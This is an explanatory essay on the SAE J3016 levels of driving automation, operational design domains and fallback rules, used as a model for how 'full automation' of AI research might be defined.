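# SAE driving automation levels and operational design domains as a model for defining full automation of AI research

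## The SAE levels of driving automation and why AI research might borrow them

The SAE J3016 standard sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation), and defines the terms used to describe it. People who call a car "Level 2" or a robotaxi "Level 4" are using these levels. SAE International, an association of engineers and technical experts in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries, publishes the standard, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a matching version. The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has 41 pages, nearly half of them definitions.

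J3016 is a voluntary classification and contains no safety requirements. An engineer may find that a feature sold as Level 4 sometimes relies on a remote person to take over and therefore belongs at Level 3, but the committee says it would be wrong to call the feature "non-compliant" or "unsafe" for that reason. The US Department of Transportation nevertheless used the levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking.

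AI research has a similar vocabulary problem. AI systems now do part of the work of building AI, and people ask when they will do all of it, often without agreeing on what "all of it" means. The SAE driving standard is one of the better-developed attempts to divide a skilled human activity between people and machines, so it is a natural model to borrow from.

### How the standard developed

The SAE levels are largely based on a set that researchers at Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) published in 2013, in a study of the legal consequences of vehicle automation. According to SAE International, its task force reviewed the study, talked to the institute and adopted most of the scheme, on the principle that a new standard should change only what it must. The task force added a level for full automation, which the German scheme lacked. It also renamed the levels and added supporting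 terms, including the dynamic driving task, on which the definitions of all the levels depend.

SAE International published the first edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014), in January 2014 as an Information Report. It was 12 pages long, according to committee member Bryant Walker Smith in *SAE Levels of Driving Automation*. It listed all six levels but defined only the top three in detail. The next edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), was a 30-page Recommended Practice that defined every level in detail. The June 2018 edition added terms, corrected a few errors and tried to clear up what SAE International called "frequently misunderstood concepts". *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a tenth-anniversary retrospective,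 describes how the standard's emphasis gradually changed as it grew from common terminology for engineers to include the roles of the people in and around the vehicle.

Also in 2018, SAE and ISO formed a joint working group, which produced a version dated 30 April 2021. SAE Update (2022) counts it as the fourth. The group kept the six levels but gave Levels 1 and 2 the collective name "driver support", which, as the Open Road Law Blog observed, ended the confusing practice of describing Level 1 systems as automated. It also clarified the distinction between Levels 3 and 4 and defined remote assistance and remote driving, two ways a person can help a vehicle from a distance. In SAE International's interview *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE committee, compared J3016 to a constitution because it holds the basic terms and other committees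 write more detailed definitions consistent with them.

No later edition has replaced the fourth edition of J3016, which a March 2026 catalogue entry lists as current, but a revision seems to be on the way. ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), numbered PAS 22736, differs from J3016 only in its number, name and minor editorial details. One catalogue places PAS 22736 at the stage "to be revised", with a completion date of 30 October 2025 for that stage, and in September 2026 the British Standards Institution still listed it as current but under review. A fifth edition of J3016 could therefore change some of the boundaries described below.

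### The dynamic driving task

To say how much of driving a machine does, the SAE committee first had to define driving. It started from a 1985 paper by J. A. Michon on models of driver behaviour, which divides a driver's effort into three kinds. Strategic effort is deciding whether, when and where to travel, and by which route. Tactical effort is manoeuvring in traffic, such as deciding to overtake, choosing a suitable speed or checking the mirrors. Operational effort is making split-second, largely unthinking corrections to steering, brakes and accelerator to stay in lane or avoid a sudden obstacle.

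The dynamic driving task comprises all the real-time operational and tactical functions that a vehicle needs in on-road traffic. SAE International lists six subtasks, without claiming that the list is complete:

1. controlling sideways motion by steering (operational);
2. controlling forward motion by accelerating and slowing down (operational);
3. monitoring the driving environment, which means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events and preparing a response (operational and tactical);
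4. carrying out the response (operational and tactical);
5. planning manoeuvres (tactical);
6. making the vehicle noticeable to others with lights, horn, signals or gestures (tactical).

The committee groups monitoring and responding together as "object and event detection and response", which means watching the road and acting on what one sees. Steering and speed control were already in ordinary production cars by 2021, but Wendling said in an interview that year that complete detection and response was the tough part of the technical challenge.

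Strategic decisions are outside the dynamic driving task at every level. The user of a Level 5 vehicle still enters a destination. Navigation software may choose the route, and a ride-hailing fleet's software may choose the timing, route and even destination of each car. The committee treats all of this as carrying out the purposes of a user, who in the fleet's case is the person or company that dispatches it. A robotaxi company that replaces its human dispatchers with an algorithm has therefore automated commercially valuable work without raising the level of its cars.

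The same boundary applies to remote helpers. Suppose a driverless car stops at unannounced roadworks and a person in an operations centre sends it a new path around them. That is remote assistance, and the car is still performing the whole driving task. If that person then tells the car which customer to collect next, the committee counts this as dispatching, which is a separate function even when one employee does both.

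### The six levels

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its makers designed it for, such as types of road, places, weather, speeds and times of day. The fallback is the response when the system fails or leaves that domain. Either a person takes over the driving or the vehicle comes to a safe stop. The table condenses the 2021 edition's summary of the levels.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who performs the fallback | Is the domain limited? |
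|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver and system, one function each | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 2: Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 3: Conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user, who becomes the driver | Yes |
| 4: High driving automation | System | System | System | Yes |
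| 5: Full driving automation | System | System | System | No |

An ordinary trip shows what the cells mean in practice. A woman drives from a suburb to a shop in the city centre. Her car has four features from the committee's own examples: adaptive cruise control, highway driving assistance, a freeway traffic-jam feature and automated valet parking.

She pulls out of her drive at Level 0. Her car has automatic emergency braking, but this does not change the level, because it acts only briefly in a dangerous situation and does not change her role. Under J3016, driving automation must be sustained, meaning the system keeps performing its part of the task both between events on the road and through them. Conventional cruise control does not meet this requirement because it holds a set speed whatever the car in front does, so a driver who uses it is still at Level 0.

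On a faster road she switches on adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature that adjusts her speed to keep a distance from the car ahead. She still steers and watches both the road and the feature, and she brakes if it lets the gap shrink in a curve. On the freeway she switches on the highway feature, which steers as well as controlling speed, and the car is now at Level 2. She is still driving by the committee's definition, because the feature cannot recognise or respond to some events, and she has to catch them without waiting for a warning.

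Then the traffic thickens and the Level 3 traffic-jam feature becomes available. While it is engaged, she may stop watching the road, provided that she can take over when the system prompts her, which it does as soon as the jam clears. She drives the last stretch through the city herself, gets out at the entrance to a car park and sends the car off to find a space. The parking feature is Level 4, so if something breaks on the ramp, the system has to bring the car to a safe stop without human help. A Level 5 feature could have driven her from door to door on this trip and on practically any other that a typical driver could manage, though she would still have chosen which shop to visit and when.

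From Level 2 upward, each step mainly changes one column of the table. The system takes over watching the road at Level 3 and the fallback at Level 4, and at Level 5 it is no longer limited to a particular domain. Wendling said in the SAE International interview that the committee wanted "a very bright line" between Levels 2 and 3, because that is where the person in the driver's seat stops driving. The steps are not equally large, and the table doesn't show how hard any of them is to build.

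### Features, not vehicles

The woman in the example used five levels in one trip in the same car, so no single level describes her car. A level describes a feature, and it describes the driving only while that feature is engaged. The committee therefore advises against the phrases "automated vehicle" and "autonomous vehicle", which imply that the vehicle, rather than the driving, is automated. It prefers terms that are longer but exact. A car is "Level 3 ADS-equipped" if it has a Level 3 automated driving system, and "Level 3 ADS-operated" while that system is doing the driving.

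The distinction between feature and vehicle still holds in principle for a vehicle built solely for driverless operation, but it has little practical effect because the vehicle never drives without the feature. Everyday usage ignores the distinction. For example, the title of Božović (2026), *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, applies the level to the robotaxi company's cars.

A level also describes the role the design gives a person, regardless of what that person actually does. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is negligent, but the feature is still Level 1, not Level 3. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, says that developers make a promise when they state a feature's level and domain. They tell the public what the feature can do, and therefore what people still have to do.

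This applies fairly easily to AI. The same language model can suggest single lines of code to a programmer in the morning and run a batch of experiments unattended overnight. The division of labour differs between the two uses, and a claim about "the model's level of automation" would hide that difference, just as a claim about the level of the woman's car would.

### AI research and the word "full"

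AI research and development is the work of creating better AI systems. It includes choosing questions, designing experiments, writing code, preparing data, training models, testing the results and working out what they mean. Most of this work happens on computers, which is one reason to expect AI systems to take over large parts of it.

People want to know when AI research will run without them because AI systems that can do this research can help build the next generation, making progress depend less on how many skilled researchers a company can hire. How much faster progress would then be is disputed, since experiments would still take time and computing power. The timing also matters for oversight, because researchers who write the code and read the results can notice when something has gone wrong, and they lose much of that ability if they leave the work. Forecasters also need an event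 defined clearly enough to settle a bet, and developers or regulators who tie safeguards to a threshold need to be able to tell when a system has crossed it.

"Full automation" is a poor name for a milestone in AI research as long as it can mean several things. It may mean that AI performs all the tasks, which would exclude a laboratory where AI writes every line of code but people design the experiments. It may mean that AI works in all conditions, which would exclude a system that can carry out every step of a two-day experiment with a clear numerical score but fails on a year-long project whose results nobody can check quickly. Or it may mean that the work needs no human at all, which would exclude a system that handles every task in every field but stops once a week until an engineer fixes a crashed training run. A company and its critics could therefore agree on every fact about a laboratory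 and still disagree about whether its research is fully automated.

The table of driving levels lists the tasks in its first two columns, the human standing by in the third, and the conditions in the last. SAE International reserves the word "full" for Level 5, where the system performs the whole dynamic driving task and the fallback, with no limit on its domain. SAE says it is incorrect to call a Level 4 shuttle confined to a city centre "fully automated". At least one scale for AI research, which runs from AL0 to AL5, already rates how much of a given task AI performs. The comparison raises the question of whether a scheme for research should also separate the conditions and the fallback, as the driving standard does.

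The comparison looks strained when it comes to strategic decisions. The driving standard can define full automation cleanly in part because it leaves these decisions out. The omission matters little in driving, because the passenger decides where to go and a poor choice of destination is not a driving error. In research, choosing the question is a large part of the skill, and many researchers would call it the largest. If a definition of full research automation also leaves out strategic decisions, a field could count as fully automated while people still set all of its research directions. If the definition includes them, it demands more than even SAE Level 5 does.

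The boundary could fall in a different place for research. Wendling has stressed that J3016 is a convention and "could be other than it is". One could treat a broad aim, such as a model that makes fewer errors in long calculations, as the destination that people supply, and count everything after it as the task. The SAE committee, however, also classes the choice of route as strategic. The research counterpart of a route is the choice of which approach to try first and when to abandon it, and few people would accept that a system had fully automated research if it left those choices to someone else.

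## Operational design domains and what full driving automation requires

SAE International defines an operational design domain as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system or feature "is specifically designed to function". These conditions may include limits on weather, place and time, as well as road or traffic features that must be present or absent, such as clear lane markings or pedestrians. The list in the 2021 text is not exhaustive. The committee called this idea the "driving mode" in the first edition but later dropped the phrase as imprecise because it left out many of the conditions that matter.

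SAE International's standard has been revised since 2021. A reseller's catalogue lists a 52-page edition dated September 2026 as the current revision, replacing the catalogue entry of March 2026. The new edition contains new short descriptions of the levels, with a warning that they "are NOT the definitions". Published work on operational design domains and Level 5 still uses the 2021 definitions or earlier ones.

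The committee's examples of domains range from broad to very narrow. An adaptive cruise control feature may have a domain of freeways in fair weather. A driverless truck's domain may be a single sea port and the specific roads to a distribution centre 30 miles away, in daytime only. Another vehicle is limited to one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Each feature has one domain, which can combine several conditions, and the feature works as designed only when all of them hold. A feature for dry freeways is therefore outside its domain on a wet freeway or a dry country road.

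Most limits reflect what the technology can do, but some have other causes. A small shuttle may stay off freeways because its body and motor are unsuited to them, even if its software could handle them. A company may also leave out a district because it expects little revenue there.

### Writing a domain down

J3016 describes domains in much less detail than the roles of people and systems, because so many different domains are possible at each level. Other standards provide more detail. ISO 34503 sorts a domain's conditions into scenery (including the zone and the drivable area, with its surface, edges, lane markings and signs), environmental conditions (including weather and light) and dynamic elements (including other traffic). The British Standards Institution's PAS 1883 and OpenODD, a format from the standards association ASAM, serve the same purpose.

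A specification of this kind can become very long. Engineers need the detail to argue that a system is safe, but it makes two systems hard to compare. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters, 2024) therefore reduces ISO 34503 to six fields that a regulator or journalist could read. The last column of the table fills them in for an invented robotaxi service in a US city.

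| Field | Options | The invented robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Any country, or a country code | US |
| Road users | All mixed traffic; mixed traffic without pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists; automated vehicles only | All mixed traffic |
| Road types | Any; highway, with or without access roads and roadworks; urban; country; special roads such as parking garages | Urban |
| Weather and light | Any; daylight only or night as well; dry only, wet as well, or ice and snow as well; fog | Day and night, dry or wet, no ice, snow or fog |
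| Speed | No limit of its own, or below 7, 12, 25, 60 or 130 km/h | Below 60 km/h (37 mph) |
| Additional requirements | Free text | Inside the mapped service area |

In the notation of Betz and colleagues, with the SAE level in front, the service is written as `4 | US | * | U | NR | v3 | mapped area`. The N stands for night driving and the R for rain. Adding an F would extend the domain to fog, and replacing the R with an I would extend it to ice and snow.

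The short form is clear because it leaves out detail. It omits wind and temperature, for example, so the operator of a high-sided truck would have to enter a wind limit in the free-text field. It also omits the street-by-street boundary of the service area. An engineer would still need the long specification, but a city official could tell from two letters whether the cars run at night in the rain.

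### A robotaxi from the middle of its area to the edge

Betz and colleagues report that Waymo has run a commercial robotaxi service in San Francisco since August 2023, after years of trials there and in Phoenix. The invented service is broadly similar, and one evening's trip shows how its domain works.

At nine o'clock at night, a rider asks for a car to a restaurant. Both the rider and the restaurant are inside the mapped area, and the domain includes darkness and the cars, cyclists and pedestrians on the way. If the rider had asked to go to the airport, which is outside the mapped area, the app would have refused the trip. Under J3016, a Level 4 system permits engagement and operation only within its domain. J3016 doesn't prescribe an app, but refusing the trip is the simplest way to keep the car within the domain.

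On the way it starts to rain. The domain includes wet streets, so the car has to keep driving, and the company can't blame the weather if it drives badly. A few streets later, a crew has closed a lane without notice. The company did not exclude roadworks, so the car is still inside its domain and has to handle the closure, if necessary with advice from a remote assistant. In August, AVSC (2026), an industry safety consortium, published guidance on training remote assistants.

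The road then crosses a bridge covered by a thin bank of fog. Fog is outside the domain, but under J3016 a brief change in conditions does not always count as leaving it. The system determines when the change calls for a fallback. J3016 gives the example of a Level 3 highway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature can keep driving by using a digital map or following the vehicle ahead. When they fade again for longer, it asks the person to take over. Likewise, the robotaxi can cross the bridge if it can still drive properly through a few seconds of thin fog.

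On the far side, thick fog covers the whole district. A Level 3 car would now ask someone to drive. The robotaxi is Level 4, so it has to respond without human help. It slows down, pulls in somewhere out of the traffic and switches on its hazard lights, which brings it to a minimal risk condition. For the minute this takes, the car is driving in fog, outside its domain, which J3016 allows for during a fallback. The rider is safe but has not reached the restaurant.

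The geographical boundary is easier to handle than the fog. The software has both the boundary and the car's position, so it can plan routes that stay inside the area. Problems arise only if something forces the car towards the boundary, such as a police officer diverting traffic onto an unmapped street. The car must then find another route within the area or stop before it leaves.

### Detecting the edge

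Level 3 and Level 4 systems monitor and enforce their own limits. Level 1 and Level 2 features need not, and the driver decides whether it is appropriate to switch them on. Adaptive cruise control intended for freeways in fair weather may therefore keep working in a downpour on a country road, and the driver must realise that the conditions are wrong for it.

A system can easily check limits on time with a clock, on location with satellite positioning and a map, and on speed from its wheels. Weather, light and the state of the road are harder to check, because the system has to infer them from the sensors it also uses to drive, and bad conditions often degrade those sensors. The Robot Report, a robotics news site, gives the example of snow gathering on the front of a lidar unit, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, so that it returns no three-dimensional data. The system can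 then no longer use its lidar to measure snowfall. At best it can detect that the sensor is blocked and treat that as a sign that it is leaving its domain.

A Level 4 system must perform the fallback itself, so it has to detect the limit while it can still drive. Suppose the robotaxi can drive safely in fog only when visibility is at least 80 metres. If the company set the limit at exactly 80 metres, the car would have to look for a stopping place in fog that was already too thick for it. A prudent company would set the limit well above 80 metres, which makes the designed domain smaller than the range of conditions the car can handle.

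A car can also perform badly in conditions it was designed for. Suppose the company tested too little in the rain, and its cars brake late on wet cobbles. J3016 defines the domain as the conditions the makers designed the system for, so wet cobbles are still inside it. The 2023 draft of ISO 34503, as quoted by Betz and colleagues, defines it as the conditions in which the system "can perform the dynamic driving task safely during a trip". Under that definition, wet cobbles were never in the domain, even if the company announced that they were.

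Each definition suits a different purpose. The J3016 version is easier to apply when classifying a feature, since a company can state its intention before the first car leaves the factory. Someone deciding whether to get into the car needs to know what it can do safely, which only evidence can establish. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (Warg, Thorsén and colleagues, 2023) observes that engineers treat the domain as a key concept in safety assurance because it marks the limits of what the function can do, although J3016 does not explicitly discuss this use.

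Neither definition covers how often the right conditions will occur. A freeway feature that needs dry roads and clear air would be available on most days in Phoenix but on far fewer in Bergen, even though its operational design domain is the same in both cities.

### The boundary between Level 4 and Level 5

Level 4 and Level 5 systems perform the same driving task and the same fallback. In the 2021 definitions, they differ only in that Level 4 performance is "ODD-specific", meaning limited to an operational design domain, while Level 5 performance is not. Fernández Llorca (2021), in *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*, points out that the word "driverless" doesn't distinguish the two levels, because it doesn't specify whether the domain is limited.

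The domain limit means that a person may still have to drive to complete a trip. A Level 4 freeway feature can alert its passenger shortly before the exit that it is time to drive. If the passenger is asleep, the car stops safely but does not continue the trip. The plain-language guide *Driving Automation Definitions* therefore distinguishes having to drive "to maintain safety" from having to drive "to reach your destination". Similarly, the short descriptions in the September 2026 edition say that human driving is "not needed to mitigate risk" at Level 4 and simply "not needed" at Level 5.

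A Level 4 domain can be very small. J3016 classifies as Level 4 the people movers and airport shuttles that have run for decades on fixed courses, with barriers keeping everything else out. By its account, a Level 3 feature that drives on open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather needs far more capable technology, despite its lower level. This is possible because the division of roles and the range of conditions are independent, and J3016 combines them into one scale for simplicity. An accurate description of any feature from Level 1 to Level 4 therefore has to give both the level and the domain, a combination that J3016 calls a usage specification.

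A feature's level alone is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that the developer PlusAI aims to begin commercial deployment of its system in factory-built Level 4 heavy trucks in 2027. A parking feature that saves its owner a short walk across a car park is also Level 4. Betz and colleagues add that one Level 4 vehicle may be able to drive at night while another cannot, and that a one-off research car might cover a whole city under safety arrangements that would not scale to wider use.

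### Dividing Level 4 by road type

One response is to divide Level 4 into smaller classes. Betz and colleagues describe a proposal by Chen and colleagues for five sublevels based on the road:

- Level 4-A: dedicated guideways
- Level 4-B: expressways
- Level 4-C: well-structured roads
- Level 4-D: roads with limited structure
- Level 4-E: disorganised areas

The airport shuttle would be 4-A, and a robotaxi on marked city streets would probably be 4-C. J3016 rules out fractional levels such as 2.5 or 4.7 because they make it unclear who does what. That objection doesn't apply to these letters, since the system performs the whole driving task and the fallback in all five classes.

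Their weakness is that they specify only the type of road. One car at 4-C could stop at dusk while another runs all night. The sequence also looks like a ranking by difficulty, which may be wrong when weather varies. A car that drives on expressways in snow could well be harder to build than one that drives on well-structured streets in sunshine.

The six-field description avoids this problem because it doesn't force the conditions into one order, though few passengers would learn to read it. Betz and colleagues also add a readiness scale, modelled on the one NASA uses for new technology, because two systems with the same level and domain may have been tested to very different extents. A system that works only in simulation scores 3 or 4. A score of 5 requires a full vehicle, and a score of 6 requires vehicles on the road. The robotaxi company's planned service and its finished service would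 have the same level and domain but different readiness scores.

### The Level 5 definition, clause by clause

The 2021 text defines Level 5 as "sustained and unconditional" performance of the driving task and the fallback. A note to the definition gives "unconditional" a much weaker meaning than the word suggests.

According to the note, the designers have placed no weather, time-of-day or geographical restrictions on where and when the system can operate the vehicle. This describes the system's design and doesn't guarantee that the car will complete every trip. In its public chart for the same edition, SAE International (2021) states that a Level 5 feature can drive "under all conditions". That phrase is easier to remember but, taken literally, requires far more than the definition does.

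The system must be able to drive in all road conditions in which a "typically skilled human driver" can reasonably operate a conventional vehicle. J3016 covers only public roads and other places with public access, such as car parks and open campuses, so the system doesn't have to be able to drive on a farm track behind a locked gate.

The benchmark specifies the range of conditions a Level 5 car must handle, but not how well it must drive in them. One Level 5 car might crash less often than people do and another more often, and both would still be Level 5 under J3016. Warg and colleagues summarise the clause as requiring "at least the same capabilities as a proficient human driver". "Proficient" sounds more demanding than the clause's "typically skilled", and "capabilities" turns a rule about where the car can drive into a rule about how well it drives.

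The 2021 text also leaves open who the typical driver is. In northern Sweden people drive on packed snow for months each year, while many drivers in Florida have never done so. If the benchmark is the typical local driver, the same car could meet it in Florida and fail it in Sweden.

A Level 5 system has to be able to drive anywhere "within its region of the world". The SAE committee concedes that a literal requirement to drive everywhere might be impossible to meet. For example, it still accepts a car as Level 5 if it can drive on all US roads but cannot cross into Canada or Mexico for legal or business reasons.

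The note lists white-out snowstorms, flooded roads and glare ice as conditions that a driver may be unable to manage. A Level 5 system may be unable to manage them too, in which case it performs the fallback, for instance by pulling over and waiting for the weather to change. A car that does this is still Level 5, but it needs a way to stop safely in bad weather as well as after a breakdown.

The new short description of Level 5, from September 2026, makes the human benchmark explicit with the phrase "under all conditions in which humans can drive". It is clearer than the old name, "full driving automation". Neither "full" nor the qualifier "typically skilled" appears anywhere in the new list of descriptions. The descriptions are not the definitions, so the boundary itself may be unchanged. Still, the committee no longer relies on the word "full" to explain the top level, which matters for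 anyone who wants to borrow it from the driving standard.

### Five hard cases

A Level 5 car may pull over in a white-out, but it has to keep going in ordinary snowfall that a typical driver would get through at a lower speed. A car designed to stop whenever snow hides the lane markings has a weather limit, so it is Level 4 even if its makers call it Level 5. The difficult case is heavy snow in which some drivers carry on and others turn back. The only guidance in the 2021 text for this case is the word "reasonably", so two careful engineers could classify the same car differently.

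A legal ban seems simpler at first. If a state outlaws driverless cars, the ban doesn't change the technology. By the committee's reasoning about Canada and Mexico, a car therefore keeps its level even though it can no longer legally drive there.

J3016 is less clear about limits set for business reasons. The committee accepts such a limit at a national border as compatible with Level 5. But it also says in a footnote that a manufacturer may limit a domain because of expected revenue or its approach to risk, and a feature with a limited domain is not Level 5. Both statements could apply to a company whose robotaxis could drive anywhere in the country but serve only one profitable city. The most likely reading is that the exception covers only the outer border of a large region, so the city service is Level 4 for as long as the cars are confined to the city. J3016 doesn't specify how large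 the region has to be.

A system that depends on maps is harder still to classify. One of the committee's examples of a Level 5 vehicle can operate on "all mapped roads in the US that are navigable by a human driver", which seems to allow a car to need a map. But the note to the definition rules out geographical restrictions that come from the design, and a car that can't drive on an unmapped road has one. The example and the note are consistent if "mapped" means shown on an ordinary road map, which covers nearly every public road. They conflict if the car needs a detailed scan of each street, made in advance by a survey vehicle. Its domain is then limited to the streets the company has scanned, which leaves out many that a human driver can use. Such a car would be Level 4 until the scans covered practically the whole network and were kept up to date.

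Last, suppose an American car can drive itself on every road in the United States but can't drive on the left in Britain. The 2021 text can be read either way on whether this car is Level 5. Under the note, a car needs to be able to drive only within its own region, which suggests that it is. The committee's explanation of the regional exception suggests that it isn't, because the exception covers only limits that don't come from the technology. This limit does, since a typical American driver can manage in Britain. The first reading is more practical, because under the second a car would need to handle every country's traffic rules before it could be Level 5 in any of them.

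### Could anyone reach Level 5, or prove it?

Betz and colleagues set Level 5 aside because they think nobody can expect it "in the next decades", since it would mean driving everywhere, at all times and in every condition. The SAE definition is still very demanding, but it is less strict than that. It doesn't require a car to drive in conditions that a typical driver couldn't manage, or on roads outside its region. The Robot Report identifies weather and road types as the biggest obstacles, because rain, sleet and snow make sensors less effective and many rural roads have no markings. These are reasons to expect Level 5 to be difficult, but they don't show that it is impossible, since people already drive on unmarked roads in the rain.

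Verification is a more serious problem. According to the committee, no practical set of tests can conclusively establish a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it knows about the feature's design, development and testing, and the level describes what the feature is meant to do. At Level 4, a tester can at least try the roads, speeds and weather in the written domain. A Level 5 feature must work in any conditions that a typically skilled driver could reasonably manage, and nobody has a complete list of those.

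Evidence from the road can't easily settle whether a feature is Level 5. A million successful trips may not include a flooded underpass at night with a police officer waving traffic the wrong way. A failure isn't decisive either, because the SAE committee says that a feature designed as Level 5 does not automatically drop to Level 4 when it meets a particular road it can't handle. That rule is sensible for a single odd junction, but it doesn't specify how many such roads would make the Level 5 claim untenable. A claim that an AI system can do research of any kind would face the same difficulty.

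Defenders of the scheme can reply that Level 5 is a category, not a target. J3016 uses the numbers to name different arrangements, not to rank their merit or sophistication or to predict the order in which products will arrive. The scale needs a top, and the committee describes Level 5 as the inverse of Level 0. Keeping it separate from Level 4 is also useful in practice, because only a Level 5 vehicle would meet all the travel needs of someone who can't drive, as an ordinary car does for someone who can. A blind woman may have an excellent Level 4 robotaxi service in her city that can't take her to visit a friend in a village outside its boundary.

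This is a good answer to the complaint that Level 5 is out of reach, because an empty category does no harm, but a weaker answer to the complaint about verification. If nobody can check the label, it reflects the maker's intent, which the committee openly accepts for all the levels. Engineers can work with such a vocabulary. But if a law or contract took effect when a company reached Level 5, the company could declare that it had done so, and others would have no agreed way to dispute it.

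There is little sign of a Level 5 system in service in 2026. PlusAI is aiming for Level 4, and regulators are writing rules for levels below 5. In August, China's industry ministry released two mandatory standards, one for Level 2 systems and one for Levels 3 and 4, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*. The first takes effect in January 2027 and the second in July. AVSC's guidance on remote assistance covers both Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles, but guidance can cover Level 5 before any such vehicle exists.

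This evidence is indirect and doesn't rule out that some company claims Level 5 for a prototype. J3016 would allow this, because a test vehicle takes the level its makers intend for the finished product, even while a safety driver intervenes. A company could therefore call a car Level 5 long before testing it in winter.

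## The fallback: who takes over when the system cannot continue

In SAE International's 2021 text, the fallback is the response when a driving system fails or leaves its operational design domain. A person performs it by taking over the driving or by bringing the vehicle to a safe stop. An automated driving system, meaning one at Levels 3 to 5, performs it only by bringing the vehicle to a safe stop.

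Three other terms go with it:

- A request to intervene is an alert from a Level 3 system telling a person to perform the fallback promptly.
- A fallback-ready user is the person who receives that alert. This person must be qualified and able to drive the vehicle, and receptive both to requests and to obvious failures.
- A minimal risk condition is a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue.

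J3016 treats driving and the fallback as separate abilities. A system that can drive well on a freeway for hours but cannot reliably get itself to safety when a sensor fails is Level 3. Reaching a minimal risk condition is a third function, which a person performing the fallback may not need. In one of the committee's examples, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature comes upon a crash scene and prompts its user to drive. The user steers around the wreck and drives on without stopping.

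A relevant failure is a malfunction, in the driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving. A Level 2 feature that briefly loses track of a faded lane line does not call for a fallback, because it has only reached one of its design limits, which the driver is there to cover.

### One failure at Levels 2, 3 and 4

Suppose a car is following a van along a freeway at 60 miles per hour when its forward radar stops working. The system needs the radar to judge the distance to the van.

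At Level 2, the woman in the driver's seat has been watching the van because she is supervising the feature. The feature may warn her and switch off, or it may keep driving while the gap shrinks. In her 2021 SAE interview with Brooke and Visnic, Wendling said that Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free Level 2 feature, does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong. It therefore uses a camera to check that the driver is paying attention. The woman sees the van getting closer and brakes. She was already the driver, so her fallback is to do all of the driving instead of part of it.

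At Level 3, she is answering an email when the system detects the radar failure. It issues a request to intervene and slows down, but keeps driving for several seconds while she gets ready. She puts down her phone, looks at the traffic and takes the wheel, which makes her the driver. The brakes and steering still work, so she can choose to drive home manually or stop on the shoulder.

The person in the driver's seat of a Level 4 car may be asleep when some of its sensors fail. The car uses its remaining sensors to move onto the shoulder, turns on the hazard lights, shuts off the motor and calls for roadside assistance. Some Level 4 cars would first offer to let the person drive. Under J3016, this offer is not a request to intervene, because the car can reach safety whether or not the person accepts.

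Levels 3 and 4 also differ when the user wants to take over without being asked. A Level 3 system must give up control on request, since the user may have noticed a fault that the system does not monitor, such as a broken suspension part. A Level 4 system may delay the handover until it is safe, for example if the car is in a tight curve or in a fast convoy with gaps too small for a human driver. Its designers may also rule out human takeover.

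A Level 3 user's duty goes slightly beyond answering requests to take over. If a tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to one side, J3016 expects the user to notice and respond even if no alert sounds. The committee calls this receptivity and distinguishes it from monitoring. People notice a fire alarm or a ringing telephone in the same way, without watching for it. A Level 3 user doesn't have to notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror, because the loss is not apparent and does not affect the system's driving. In September 2026, SAE International included both duties in its new short description of Level 3, under which a person must drive after "an alert or evident vehicle malfunction".

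The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a car industry association, adds that a licensed driver must always be available to resume driving. So the woman may read, but she may not sleep or climb into the back seat.

### What the 2021 edition clarified about Levels 3 and 4

Many Level 3 cars can do part of the fallback themselves, which blurs the line between Level 3 and Level 4. SAE Update (2021) listed this partial fallback among the points the fourth edition clarified, along with the role of the fallback-ready user and the alerts a Level 4 car may give.

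Wendling explained the distinction to Brooke and Visnic with the example of a car that detects a failure and pulls onto the shoulder. If the same failure occurs on a bridge without shoulders, the car may have to rely on its user. This makes it a Level 3 car, even though it could have reached safety on its own almost anywhere else. A Level 4 system must be able to perform the fallback whenever its domain requires one, so a system that needs a person in even one case out of 100 is still at Level 3.

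This rule makes rare cases decisive, which is strict but sensible. The person in the seat has to stay awake for the whole trip whether the system needs help once a day or once a year, because she cannot know in advance which trips will require her to take over.

The rule has an exception for extreme failures. If a Level 4 car loses both its main and backup power, or if its computers fail completely, no system is left to perform the fallback. The committee calls such events catastrophic and rare, and it does not lower the car's level because of them. At Level 4, "without human help" therefore covers only the failures that designers can reasonably provide for.

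### Can people take over in time?

A Level 3 system depends on a person who has stopped watching the road. According to the SAE International text, the system must be able to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after it issues a request to take over, but the committee does not specify an exact number.

Wendling told Brooke and Visnic that a system cannot hand over the driving when safety is at stake and time is short, and Germany had already put this principle into law. If a child runs into the road, the Level 3 system has to brake. A request to intervene is for problems that leave some time, such as the end of a traffic jam or the failure of a sensor that the system can briefly do without.

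*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 129 studies that measured how long people need to take over. Average take-over times were typically a little under three seconds, but they ranged from less than one second to nearly 20. People took longer when they were holding a device such as a phone or looking at something other than the road. They responded faster in urgent situations, after practice in an earlier takeover, and when the request came as a sound or vibration and not only as a light. Times also varied more when the average was longer, so conditions that slowed the typical driver tended to produce some very slow ones.

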